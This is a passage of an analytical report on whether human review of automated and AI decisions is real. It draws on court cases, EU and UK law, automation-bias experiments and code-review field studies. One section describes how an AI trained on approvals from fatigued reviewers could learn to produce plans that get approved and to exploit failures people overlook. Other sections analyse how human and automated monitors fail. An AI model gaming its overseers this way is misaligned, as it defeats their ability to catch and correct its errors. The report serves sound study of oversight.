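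Policyholders sued in 2023, arguing that Cigna's own policies promised a decision by a medical director and that California law required a competent physician to make it. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case proceed. According to Courthouse News, the claim for breach of duty survived because Cigna itself had promised a human doctor. The judge also found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx. They had no evidence to rebut a Cigna medical officer's statement, which shows how hard it is for patients to find out who or what judged their claims. The case is still undecided. In August 2026, the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a timetable under which they would argue until March 2027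 over whether it can proceed as a class action.

### Four conditions for real involvement

A reviewer's judgment can reliably affect the outcome only if she has time, independent information, and the authority to refuse, and faces no penalty for refusing.

How much time a human supervisor needs depends on the decision. The EDPS observes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself under an employee's supervision killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In Chiodo and colleagues' account, the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, and warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee was looking down, allegedly at her phone. She might have prevented the crash by watching the road, but the warning came too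 late for anyone to prevent it by responding.

Independent information about a case comes from a source other than the machine. If a program misreads a payslip and shows the reviewer the figure it misread, its conclusion will seem to follow from that figure. The reviewer can discover the mistake only by checking the payslip or asking the person who earned the money.

People can have the authority to overrule a machine on paper but not in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally overrule it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above.

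Scorecards and targets can penalise people for refusing, even without formal punishment. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. For expensive treatments that needed approval in advance, the company's dashboards allowed four minutes, according to a later ProPublica story republished by PNHP, a doctors' organisation. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues saying they couldn't do the work properly in that time. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments, had targets that rewarded staff for issuing large numbers of debt notices, and many staff issued them without proper review.

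An auditor can check all four conditions through an organisation's records and staff interviews. If any condition is missing, the involvement is probably nominal. Even with all four, it may be nominal because the reviewer trusts the machine too much or doesn't care. The social worker had all four and still couldn't get her client 20 hours.

The EDPS instead lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers mistaken. Most of the examples in the table come from the EDPS.

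| Mistaken assumption | What can happen |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Many systems can't recognise such cases, or have no means of passing them on |
| Automation doesn't influence people's judgment | A recommendation steers the reviewer towards one answer |
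| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | The person accepts the output because a machine produced it |
| The operator has authority to decide | Advisers to England's exam regulator had no power to change its 2020 grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software they had not learned enough about |
| The operator has the means to override the system | Polish advisers had too many cases and no clear guidance |
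| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation makes a wrong recommendation more convincing |
| Oversight can make up for a faulty system | Many doctors lacked the time to challenge bad advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| The operator knows what to do | Basque judges often lacked the training to interpret scores for the risk of partner violence |
| The operator is able to do it | The employee in Uber's test car was not watching the road |
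| The operator has suitable intentions | Robodebt staff worked towards targets for debt notices |

Each example shows that an assumption can fail, but not how often it does. Some of the assumptions are sometimes true. The EDPS, for example, recommends explanations as an aid to oversight, but warns that they can make people rely on a system too much. The list is therefore more useful for designing a review than for deciding whether review works in general.

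### Why an override rate can't prove involvement

To show that its reviewers matter, an organisation may report how often they overrule the machine. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like the 97% approval rate for coding agents, that figure alone is not enough to tell whether people are deferring to the system or the system is usually right.

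Overruling the machine more often isn't necessarily better. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer reverses 100 decisions, of which only 20 were wrong. Her override rate matches the machine's error rate, but she has missed 80 errors and turned 80 correct decisions into errors, so the total has risen from 100 to 160.

If the machine makes E errors and the reviewer reverses R decisions, of which c were wrong, then

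errors after review = E + R − 2c

A reviewer who reverses a machine's decisions reduces the number of errors only if more than half of her reversals are right. If the machine made 100 errors and she reverses 100 decisions, the final number of errors could range from 0, if every reversal is right, to 200, if none is.

The reviewer in this example has some skill. She reversed 20% of the wrong decisions and only 0.8% of the correct ones, so she was about 25 times as likely to reverse a decision if it was wrong. If she had reversed 100 decisions at random, she would have caught about one error. She still makes things worse, because there are 99 correct decisions for every wrong one, and reversing even a small share of them introduces more errors than she catches. To break even, she could reverse no more than 20 of the 9,900 correct decisions.

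Her involvement is certainly not nominal, since 100 people got a different result because of her. The second premise requires only influence, not accuracy. An organisation that uses reviewers to reduce mistakes also needs them to be accurate. Even then, counting errors may not be enough. If each of the 20 mistakes she caught would have made someone lose their home, and each of the 80 she introduced cost the agency 10 dollars, most people would want her to continue.

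### Planted errors

The calculation above requires someone to know which decisions were wrong, and organisations usually don't. They can address this by planting cases with known answers. In airport security, Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. The screener learns at once whether she caught or missed each one, and her employer gets a record of her attention. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked on the same principle.

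If a reviewer catches 20 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 12% and 28%. Measuring how often she wrongly reverses correct decisions is harder because it happens rarely. If she reverses 0.8% of them, a test with 100 correct cases would probably produce one wrong reversal or none. The organisation would therefore need thousands of cases to tell a harmful reviewer from a useful one.

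The planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real ones. A reviewer may notice a loan application that lists the applicant's age as three and still miss a misread payslip. If she knows the organisation plants errors, she may also look harder. Planting errors is therefore a good safeguard, but the share she catches may overstate how attentive she would be without it. The organisation must also remove each planted case before it takes effect.

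Even a perfect score only measures attention. The clerk at the motor vehicle office could spot every planted mistake and still be unable to correct any. To measure influence, an organisation can have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the machine's, which the EDPS suggests for work that isn't urgent. It can then compare her initial view, the machine's proposal and the final outcome. If she disagreed with the machine in 300 cases and the outcome followed the machine in 290 of them, she had little influence, whoever was right. (The next section covers experiments on why people give way.)

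### Where the law draws the line

The legal scholar Jake Goldenfein thinks that writers on human oversight too often treat it as one thing. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* argues that the law may treat the human overseer as a final decision-maker, the operator of a system, or an input to a supply chain. European data-protection law comes closest to treating the overseer as a final decision-maker, while the EU's AI Act comes closest to treating the overseer as an operator.

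Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to face solely automated decisions with significant effects. In 2018 guidelines quoted by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, European data-protection authorities rejected the literal reading, which would let a company avoid the rule by adding a human signature. The guidelines require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and to be done by someone with the "authority and competence" to change the decision.

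The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case that drivers brought against Uber. Uber had closed their accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown the team's role to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before dismissing them, or explained what qualified its staff to judge the cases. The ruling put the burden of proof on the company, which matters because drivers cannot see how their cases were reviewed.

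In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a form of agenda control. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Chiodo and colleagues classify the lender's role as an endpoint action that had in practice become trivial monitoring. The court's test is sensible, but a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, as with the 95% in Spain, because a lender that carefully considered each application might also refuse nearly everyone with a very poor score.

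The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts this distinction into law by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. These provisions came into force in February 2026. The Act also permits many more solely automated decisions than before, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. UK law therefore defines real involvement more clearly than EU law but requires it less often.

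Article 14 of the AI Act requires more of the people who build high-risk systems. They must enable an overseer to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. At least two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it if it comes from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other features. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has told companies exactly how to comply or who the human should be.

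Employment law goes further in protecting what reviewers most often lack, the freedom to overrule the system. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. It also protects people who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including when they overrule a system. Member states have until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law. California's September 2026 law on firing deals with decisions made by AI alone and, under the state's usual timetable, would take effect in January 2027. A rule against AI-only firing is easy to apply when software dismisses a worker and nobody reviews the case. If a manager signs a list of 40 dismissals drawn up by software, whether the rule applies depends on what courts will accept as a human decision.

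None of these European or British provisions sets a minimum time for human review. Their deadlines limit how long people may take. The platform directive, for instance, requires a company to answer a worker's request for review within two weeks. Legislators may have avoided a minimum because one figure can't suit every decision, and because a reviewer can satisfy a timer by waiting for it to run out. But they could set different minimums for different kinds of decision, and inspectors could check them easily. With a one-minute minimum, Cigna's doctors would have spent at least 5,000 hours on 300,000 denials instead of 100, and the company would have had to decide whether their sign-off was worth the expense.

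## What experiments show about human reviewers

Cigna's doctors could have read each claim if they had been given a full minute for it, but they might still have signed a wrong denial. Researchers can measure how often people notice a machine's mistakes and how they respond. The worry that people won't notice is much older than current AI.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate industrial plants and aircraft because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, such as taking over in an emergency. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand get worse at it. They also struggle to monitor it, because even a highly motivated person can't pay attention to a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes a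 decision because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, no person can check in real time that it decided correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. Some of the best experiments on it now come from medicine, because researchers can give doctors cases with known answers.

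*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the harm done by wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a fictitious AI product that they believed was real and new. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These gaps include any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions, so they may overstate the harm done by wrong ones. The simulated product was also a poor one, with a 30% error rate after the first ten suggestions.

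In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a reliable AI system starts to fail. Forty-eight participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but its suggestions were right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

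The participants got 81% of the first ten cases right, when accepting every AI suggestion would have scored 90%. They got 58% of the last ten right. The AI was wrong in all of those, and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake meant agreeing with the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

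Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. The researchers expected this to help, and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends something similar. But in the last ten cases this group scored 52%, close to the 50% or so expected from guessing, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The group's unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate over the session, so on balance these participants changed right answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their own answers did fall. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who keep disagreeing with a system they believe to be 96% accurate start to doubt themselves before they doubt the system.

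The trial measured accuracy and influence but not speed. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so haste is an unlikely explanation for the result. The trial had other limitations. Eighteen of the 48 participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, and everyone worked in a quiet room without a patient to examine. The system's advice also deteriorated much faster than a real system's probably would, and always in the same order. In the last ten cases, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a further clue that something was wrong, so they can't tell how much of the result came from the bad advice and how much from the mismatch.

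Other research, by contrast, supports having people commit to a view first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view became more likely to defer to it. Both findings could be true, because recording an answer first may keep the AI from influencing that answer but can't stop a doctor from abandoning it afterward.

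Training may not be enough either. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, 44 physicians took 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The newsletter concludes that training doesn't prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but the trial can't show how much the training helped, because all 44 physicians received it.

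The most alarming results involve advice designed to mislead. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read written cases from neurological intensive care. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers steered the AI's advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% when the advice was not steered. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. The study has not yet been peer-reviewed, and written cases leave out the nurse or colleague who might have objected. Still, it exposes a weakness in checking only for results that seem odd. This catches many accidental errors, but deliberately misleading advice is written to look reasonable, and a language model can produce a plausible argument for almost anything.

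### What a person adds

The second premise in the defence of human roles is only that people influence outcomes for reasons of their own. Schlicker's participants did so, overruling the AI in more than half of the cases when it was wrong every time. But they still performed worse than they would have without it, so a hospital that had installed the AI and relied on them to catch its errors would have harmed its patients. In most of the evidence against human reviewers, people do change what the machine proposes, but often in the wrong cases.

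In 2021, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. They summarise the experiment in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. Each student could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average. When students had to accept the estimate as it stood, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust the estimate, that figure rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions.

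The students' adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they changed them by less. The experiment measured uptake, accuracy and influence, but not speed. One result is weaker than the summary's title suggests, because the drop in accuracy after advice from the model, as opposed to advice in general, was not statistically significant. The students also knew only a few facts about each stranger whose maths score was being estimated, too few to tell when an estimate was badly wrong, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when reviewers lack independent information.

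*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination seemed to help, though few experiments had tested this.

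How well people and AI did together depended a lot on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. A plausible reason for the difference is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

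However, people who are more accurate than the machine can still do worse when they work with it. In the later part of Schlicker's trial, the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI alone, but the combination scored between the two. As AI improves, there will be fewer tasks like the bird photographs, where people start with an advantage. All of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are from before the middle of 2023, so their average may overstate how much people add now. The average also doesn't show whether the errors people stopped were more serious than the ones they added.

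### Varying the time

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) tested whether people catch more errors when they have longer to look. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable automated aid, and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants looked at the image, and less time made them less accurate whether or not they had an aid. In the second, the advice came after they had looked, and less time reduced accuracy only for people working alone. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

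So time mattered, and looking first protected people from the effects of hurrying. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, also varied the time, and found that people with longer to decide were less influenced by a machine's wrong answer. They proposed giving people more time on the cases where the machine is least confident. That would be a sensible way to divide a fixed number of reviewing hours if the machine's confidence is a good guide to its errors, but cases where the machine is confidently wrong would get the quickest review.

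The tasks in these experiments were simple and took seconds per case. The results don't show whether an official with an hour for a benefits file does better than one with five minutes, which a legislator would need to know before setting a minimum review time. Schlicker's trial suggests that extra time helps only up to a point, since people who can take as long as they like may still trust a broken machine.

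### Losing the skill

The best-known medical test of Bainbridge's prediction that unused skills decay was published in 2025. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that began using AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the screen. The study compared only procedures done without the AI, before and after the doctors had begun using it for others. There were 1,443 such procedures between September 2021 and March 2022, according to eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

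A drop of six percentage points in a few months is large, and the study measured something that matters to patients. But it had no control group of doctors who never used the AI, and other things changed too. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived and 1,382, with and without AI, in the three months after. Tired doctors miss more adenomas whether or not they have used AI, so the heavier workload could have contributed to the drop.

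Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to the AI searching for them. The label "automation bias", which eWeek reports researchers are using, doesn't fit because the doctors had no machine output to accept in these procedures. A hospital can restore attention fairly quickly with reminders and rest, but a doctor who has forgotten how to spot an adenoma needs retraining, and one who trained with AI from the beginning may never have learned.

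### Approval fatigue

People who use AI agents face a different problem from the doctors, because they must repeatedly answer the same kind of question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting loss of attention approval fatigue. In the company's experiment with planted commands, people refused less often as a session went on, which fits that description.

Smaller studies suggest that users know they are doing this. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people before testing a new permission system. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. The paper warns companies not to mistake a run of approvals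 for growing trust, since the person approving may only be tired or in a hurry.

Some prompts leave out information that even a careful reader would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt left out information the user needed. (Some reports involved both.) For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever code the file contains. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often review works. It does show that fatigue is only part of the explanation, since a well-rested user would learn no more from that prompt than a tired one.

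Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline over months. They studied 11,429 GitHub reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects went down during those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

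Yu and colleagues think habit explains this best. They argue that reviewers who had only learned that the agents were reliable would have approved more code but inspected it as closely as before. But they judge inspection by reviewers' comments, which are a poor measure because even a careful reviewer has less to say about good code. The agents' code may have improved, since they received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose much more with each reviewer's experience than with calendar time, since better agents would have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. But experienced reviewers may also have approved more because they had learned which tasks to give an agent.

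The study measured what reviewers decided, but not whether they were right or how long they spent reading. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that was probably time in a queue. The final approval rate was 42.4%, far below the 97% for commands in a coding agent. Most reviews, even late ones, ended with the reviewer withholding approval or only leaving a comment.

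### When the code arrives faster

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

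The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. He et al. report the share of pull requests that received each kind of review. Multiplying those shares by the growth in volume shows roughly how the reviewers' work changed.

| For every 100 pull requests before | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | about 210 |
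| With a written comment from a reviewer | 39 | about 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | about 100 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | about 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment. The number of pull requests that no person looked at grew about ninefold. This is what one would expect if each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention.

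The effect on quality is harder to judge. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, and neither did the rate of follow-up fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers reverse a change only when its fault becomes obvious, which can take years. If quality did hold up, the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people's comments may never have prevented many faults of this kind, in which case the company lost less than the table suggests. These two explanations have very different implications for the second premise.

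Developers seem to take an agent's work seriously when they review it, so the drop in human review probably doesn't come from contempt for AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those attributed to AI were as likely to get a human review as the rest. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis, of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

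*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source projects for AI research. The share with a human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower when AI had left traces in the code. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", fewer than 30% of pull requests had a review from another person, down from about 50% in early 2024. Volume again seems to explain the lack of review better than AI authorship does.

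These field studies are more realistic than the medical experiments but worse at establishing causes. The company that He and colleagues studied was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' spending on it. A more cautious company might have slowed down to let its reviewers catch up.

### Three months as an overseer

Few studies have followed overseers long enough to learn how the work affects them. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and write feedback on how it had behaved.

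The workload was manageable, and the tutors had plenty of freedom in how they did the task. They complained that it was repetitive and that they couldn't see whether it had any effect. One called correcting the assistant "a dopamine hit", but another said that tutors "don't know whether it helps". They were also unsure what they were aiming for. One tutor noticed a problem in one conversation and then the opposite problem in the next. As the term went on, the task came up less and less in their weekly meetings.

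After two months, the researchers changed the tutors' software. A filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a page for sharing odd examples gave them a sense of community. At the same time, the researchers used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, the only time they did so. The tutors still doubted that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can't fix this if overseers never find out what their interventions achieve.

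The study had only eight tutors, so it can't support general claims, and it measured how the work felt, not its speed, accuracy or influence. But it suggests that reviewers' influence and attention may depend on each other. The course's lecturer reasonably held back the tutors' feedback to check it before it affected students. As a result, the tutors read conversations week after week while the system mostly stayed the same, and it would be surprising if they had stayed enthusiastic.

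### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that long use of AI systems weakens the attention, critical judgment and subject knowledge that reliable oversight requires. The more an agent does, the less its user understands the work and the less able she is to step in when the agent fails. If they are right, the second premise holds only for a limited time, since a reviewer who shapes outcomes in her first month may no longer do so in her second year.

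They also describe how the damage can spread to the machine. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If a tired reviewer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim, and the developer treats her approvals as a sign of good work, the system will learn to produce plans that tired people approve, even if nobody intends it. An agent might also learn which of its failures people are unlikely to notice.

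Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new data, and the evidence for its claims is uneven. The claim about attention has the most support. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and Yu's reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience, though both results have other possible explanations. The claim about ability has much weaker support. The colonoscopy study is the best evidence for it, but those doctors were doing a task with an aid, not overseeing a system, and they may have been busier. The paper also cites early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay isn't oversight either, and a brain measurement during a task doesn't show that the person has lost an ability. The training loop is plausible, but the paper gives no case in which researchers have observed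 all of it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent proposes actions for her to authorise, often as steps in a plan she has to keep in mind. That difference shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to adapt. Reviewers can also improve with practice. A reviewer who has seen a thousand of an agent's proposals knows its typical mistakes better than she did at the start, and some of what looks like declining scrutiny may be her learning where to look.

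An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give two equally skilled groups the same planted errors to find, then have one group oversee an AI system for six months while the other did the same work by hand. Afterwards, they would test both groups again with new errors. They would test everyone after a day's rest, so that fatigue could not explain the result. If only the overseers had got worse, Mitchell and colleagues would have strong evidence that oversight erodes ability. If rest restored the overseers' performance, the problem would be workload, which an employer can fix by asking people to review less.

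## Whether competition lets the human role last

An employer who keeps reviewers alert by giving each of them less to review has to hire more reviewers or let the machine make fewer decisions. A competitor that does neither will be cheaper or faster. The third premise in the defence of human roles is that sending decisions through people can last under this pressure. In 2025, executives at several technology companies promised that it would, but Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* warned that the promise "could end up as just a placeholder".

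### What a human step costs in time

Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. A newsletter post, *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, illustrates it with a meal that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Ready-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute but shorten the total time by only 23%.

If a human step takes up a share s of the original time, and everything else becomes N times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

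1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job takes a firm 100 hours, including five hours of human review. A machine then learns to do the other 95 hours of work a thousand times faster, in 5.7 minutes. The review still takes five hours, so the whole job runs only about 20 times faster. If the firm drops the review, the job becomes about 50 times faster again.

| Speed of the machine's part | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping the review |
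|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 hours | 95 hours | 1.05 times |
| 10 times faster | 14.5 hours | 9.5 hours | 1.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 6 hours | 57 minutes | 6 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 5 hours 6 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 54 times |

The reviewer does the same work in every row. Dropping her at the old speed would have saved only 5% of the time, giving a manager little reason to do it, but in the last row it would save 98%. The pressure to remove her therefore grows as the machine improves, even if she remains just as useful.

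The table overstates this pressure for two reasons. First, a firm with many jobs can start the next one while the reviewer reads, so with enough reviewers it loses little output, and the cost of review is mostly wages. Second, few processes consist only of machine work and review. If 20 of the original 100 hours are spent waiting for a supplier who is no faster than before, the job takes about 25 hours with the review and 20 without it, so dropping the review makes the job only 1.25 times as fast. A firm therefore has less reason to drop the reviewer from a process with other slow steps than from one that runs entirely on a computer.

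The human role in writing software is among the more exposed to competitive pressure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also says human code review has become a new bottleneck, citing Amdahl's law, under which the steps that haven't sped up limit the whole process. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

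*The final bottleneck*, an essay by a software developer, describes two ways to respond when review can't keep up. One is to limit what comes in, as the software project Pi does by automatically closing proposed changes from people it doesn't already trust. The other is to let machines do most of the reviewing. A company can limit what comes in only if its customers are willing to wait.

### When a reviewer is worth the money

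A firm that cares only about money will keep a reviewer if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that an action is harmful, q the chance that she catches a harmful one, L the loss it would cause, and c the cost of the review, including the delay. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, that she catches half of these, and that each would do $100,000 of damage. Her review is then worth $50 per action. If it costs $20, the firm should keep her.

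But if the firm bears only a tenth of the loss, and customers or strangers bear the rest, each review is worth only $5 to the firm, so it drops the reviewer even if nobody there is careless or mistaken. Over a million actions, the firm saves $20 million on reviews and pays $5 million more for accidents, while everyone else loses an extra $45 million.

Liability law can change the firm's calculation by making the firm pay for the harm. In this example, the reviewer becomes worth keeping once the firm bears 40% of the loss. But liability works only if the injured people can find out who harmed them and the firm can pay. A company with $1 million in assets will treat a possible loss of $100 million much as it treats a possible loss of $1 million. Compulsory insurance would help, provided the insurer charges more when nobody reviews the machine's work.

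A regulator could require a reviewer, but a firm that still bears only a tenth of the loss has little reason to care whether she catches anything. If a ten-second look costs 50 cents and satisfies the rule, the firm will probably pay for nothing more. A mandate alone therefore tends to produce nominal involvement. It works better alongside liability, which gives the firm a reason to want her to catch errors.

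The same arithmetic can justify dropping a reviewer. If she catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, her review is worth $13.60 and costs $20. Even a firm that bore the entire loss should dismiss her or fix whatever makes her miss so much. Better machines can also displace reviewers at careful firms. If an automated check already stops nine out of ten harmful actions, a review that would have been worth $50 is worth only $5, less than the $20 it costs.

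That last figure assumes that the automated check misses harmful actions at the same rate everywhere. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains why this may be wrong when similar AI models do the work and check it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 programming tasks are hard. The model that writes the code makes a mistake in half of the hard tasks and in none of the easy ones, so it makes mistakes in 5% of all tasks. The model that checks the code misses 90% of mistakes in hard tasks and none in easy ones, so it would miss 9% of mistakes planted evenly across all tasks. Because the two models fail on the same tasks, 45 mistakes per 1,000 tasks get through. A manager who knew only the averages would expect four or five, from multiplying 5% by 9%.

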